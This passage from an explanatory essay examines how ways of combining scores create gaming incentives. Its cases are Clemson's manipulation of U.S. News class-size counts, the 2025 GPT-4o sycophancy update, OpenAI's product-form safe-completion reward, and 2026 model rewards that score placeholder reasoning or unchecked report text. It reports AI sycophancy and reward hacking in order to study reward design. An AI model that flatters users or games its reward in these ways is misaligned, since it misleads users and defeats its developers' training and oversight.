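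This result is calculated from the published rule, not observed in a plan that made its care worse. To exploit the rule, a plan would have to predict thresholds that depend on its competitors. The plan would also gain more by raising its worst measure, if it could, as with the variance penalty. PQA, a pharmacy-quality organisation, reports in its summary of the 2027 payment announcement that CMS will keep the reward factor.

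### Class sizes at Clemson

The clearest example of an institution shifting effort comes from press reports of a 2009 conference talk. Inside Higher Ed reported that Watt, who headed a higher-education research group at Clemson University, described how the university had pursued a higher U.S. News ranking. Clemson cut classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, but let a class of 55 grow to 70. The Salisbury Post's *Clemson official* explains that the ranking counted classes with fewer than 20 students and classes with more than 50.

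A class of 55 was already over the upper limit, so adding students to it did not lower the ranking score. Suppose a department has two classes of 25 and one of 55. If it changes them to 19, 19 and 67, total enrollment stays at 105, and the share of classes with fewer than 20 students rises from zero to two thirds. But the average student's class grows from 41 to 50 students.

The class-size component was mainly at fault, because making a class larger did not lower the score further once the class had passed the top size threshold. Changing how the ranking combined class size with its other components would not have removed this incentive, though giving class size less weight would have weakened it. Watt also reportedly described inflated salary data and low marks for rival universities in a reputation survey, both problems of false data. She later said the reports had missed the point of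 her talk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools*.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

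In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update it discussed there added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the formula or the weights.

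An ordinary weighted sum could produce this result. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest answer leads by 0.2. Adding user feedback at more than half the primary signal's weight puts the flattering answer ahead, even though the honest answer's lead on the primary signal is unchanged. OpenAI may also have lowered the primary signal's weight or rescaled the total, either of which would have weakened that signal more directly.

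The new user-feedback component was at least partly responsible for the sycophancy, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The weights probably mattered too, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the formula raised a response's score when a component got worse, or made the score depend on other responses. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the account, notes that the account explains the decision to release the update better than how the sycophancy arose.

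Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this test shared a weakness with the reward. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will tend to pass such a test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive.

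The episode shows that adding a plausible reward signal can cause harm in a widely used product, not just in small experiments with planted rewards. It doesn't show whether gating or multiplying the signals would have prevented the harm, because OpenAI reported no training run that combined the same signals under another rule. A gate on the primary signal would have helped only if flattering answers had failed it.

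### What developers disclose about their rewards

OpenAI has published one part of a production reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trains models to answer safety-related requests. One reward model scores how helpful a response is (h), another scores how well it follows the safety policy (s), and the reward is their product:

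r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. The GPT-5 system card confirms that OpenAI used this approach in the released models.

The table compares the product with a plain average on invented scores for a request about fireworks.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
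| Full, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Useful answer with slightly too much detail | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Under the average, dangerous instructions score almost as well as a bare refusal. The product gives dangerous instructions a score of zero, but it still ranks the slightly unsafe answer above the fully safe advice. The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but the product lets greater helpfulness offset minor violations. A gate that required a perfect safety score would prevent this, but it would also make the reward depend heavily on small errors in the safety score.

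Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues tested the new method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, the first to refuse unsafe requests and the second with the new method. The second version's responses were safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. A comparison between GPT-5 and the older o3 gave similar results, but those models differ in many other ways.

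Even the controlled comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplication, because the new method also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning and rewarded helpful alternatives to a refusal. Judging by the table, a sum of the same two scores might have done worse, but the experiment did not test one. The formula covers only safety-related prompts, and the paper does not explain how OpenAI combines this reward with those for other qualities, such as writing style or user satisfaction.

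Two reports on specialised models from September 2026 give more detail. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a Cantonese reasoning model trained on this reward:

R = language × format × (0.5 × task + 0.5 × auxiliary)

The language multiplier runs from 0 to 1, and the format gate is either 0 or 1. The auxiliary score averages three measures: signs of step-by-step reasoning, answer length and reasoning length. A correct answer can't make up for the wrong language or format. But the task score, which measures correctness, is added to the auxiliary score, so a response with a wrong answer can still earn 0.5 for reasoning of the right length and style. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is risky when the auxiliary score is easier to earn than a correct answer. The developers also made the format gate reject reasoning that consists only of a placeholder such as "none", after finding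 this defect.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a model that interprets CT scans. Its reward combines the correctness of a list of abnormalities with a score for the report's structure and a penalty for reports outside a target length. The penalty discourages the model from giving only the list, a shortcut similar to the bare guesses in the maths experiments. The structure score gives 55% of its points for organ headings and their order, and it does not check whether the text under them is clinically correct. A report with a correct list and false statements in its text could therefore earn full marks. Combining the components differently would not fix this, because none of them checks that text.

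Such disclosures let outsiders find a weakness by studying the formula before it appears in use. Without the formula, as with GPT-4o, they can see that a model's behaviour has worsened but can't tell whether the developer chose a bad signal, gave a good one the wrong weight or combined the signals badly. They therefore can't tell from the public record how often aggregation rules cause problems in commercial training.
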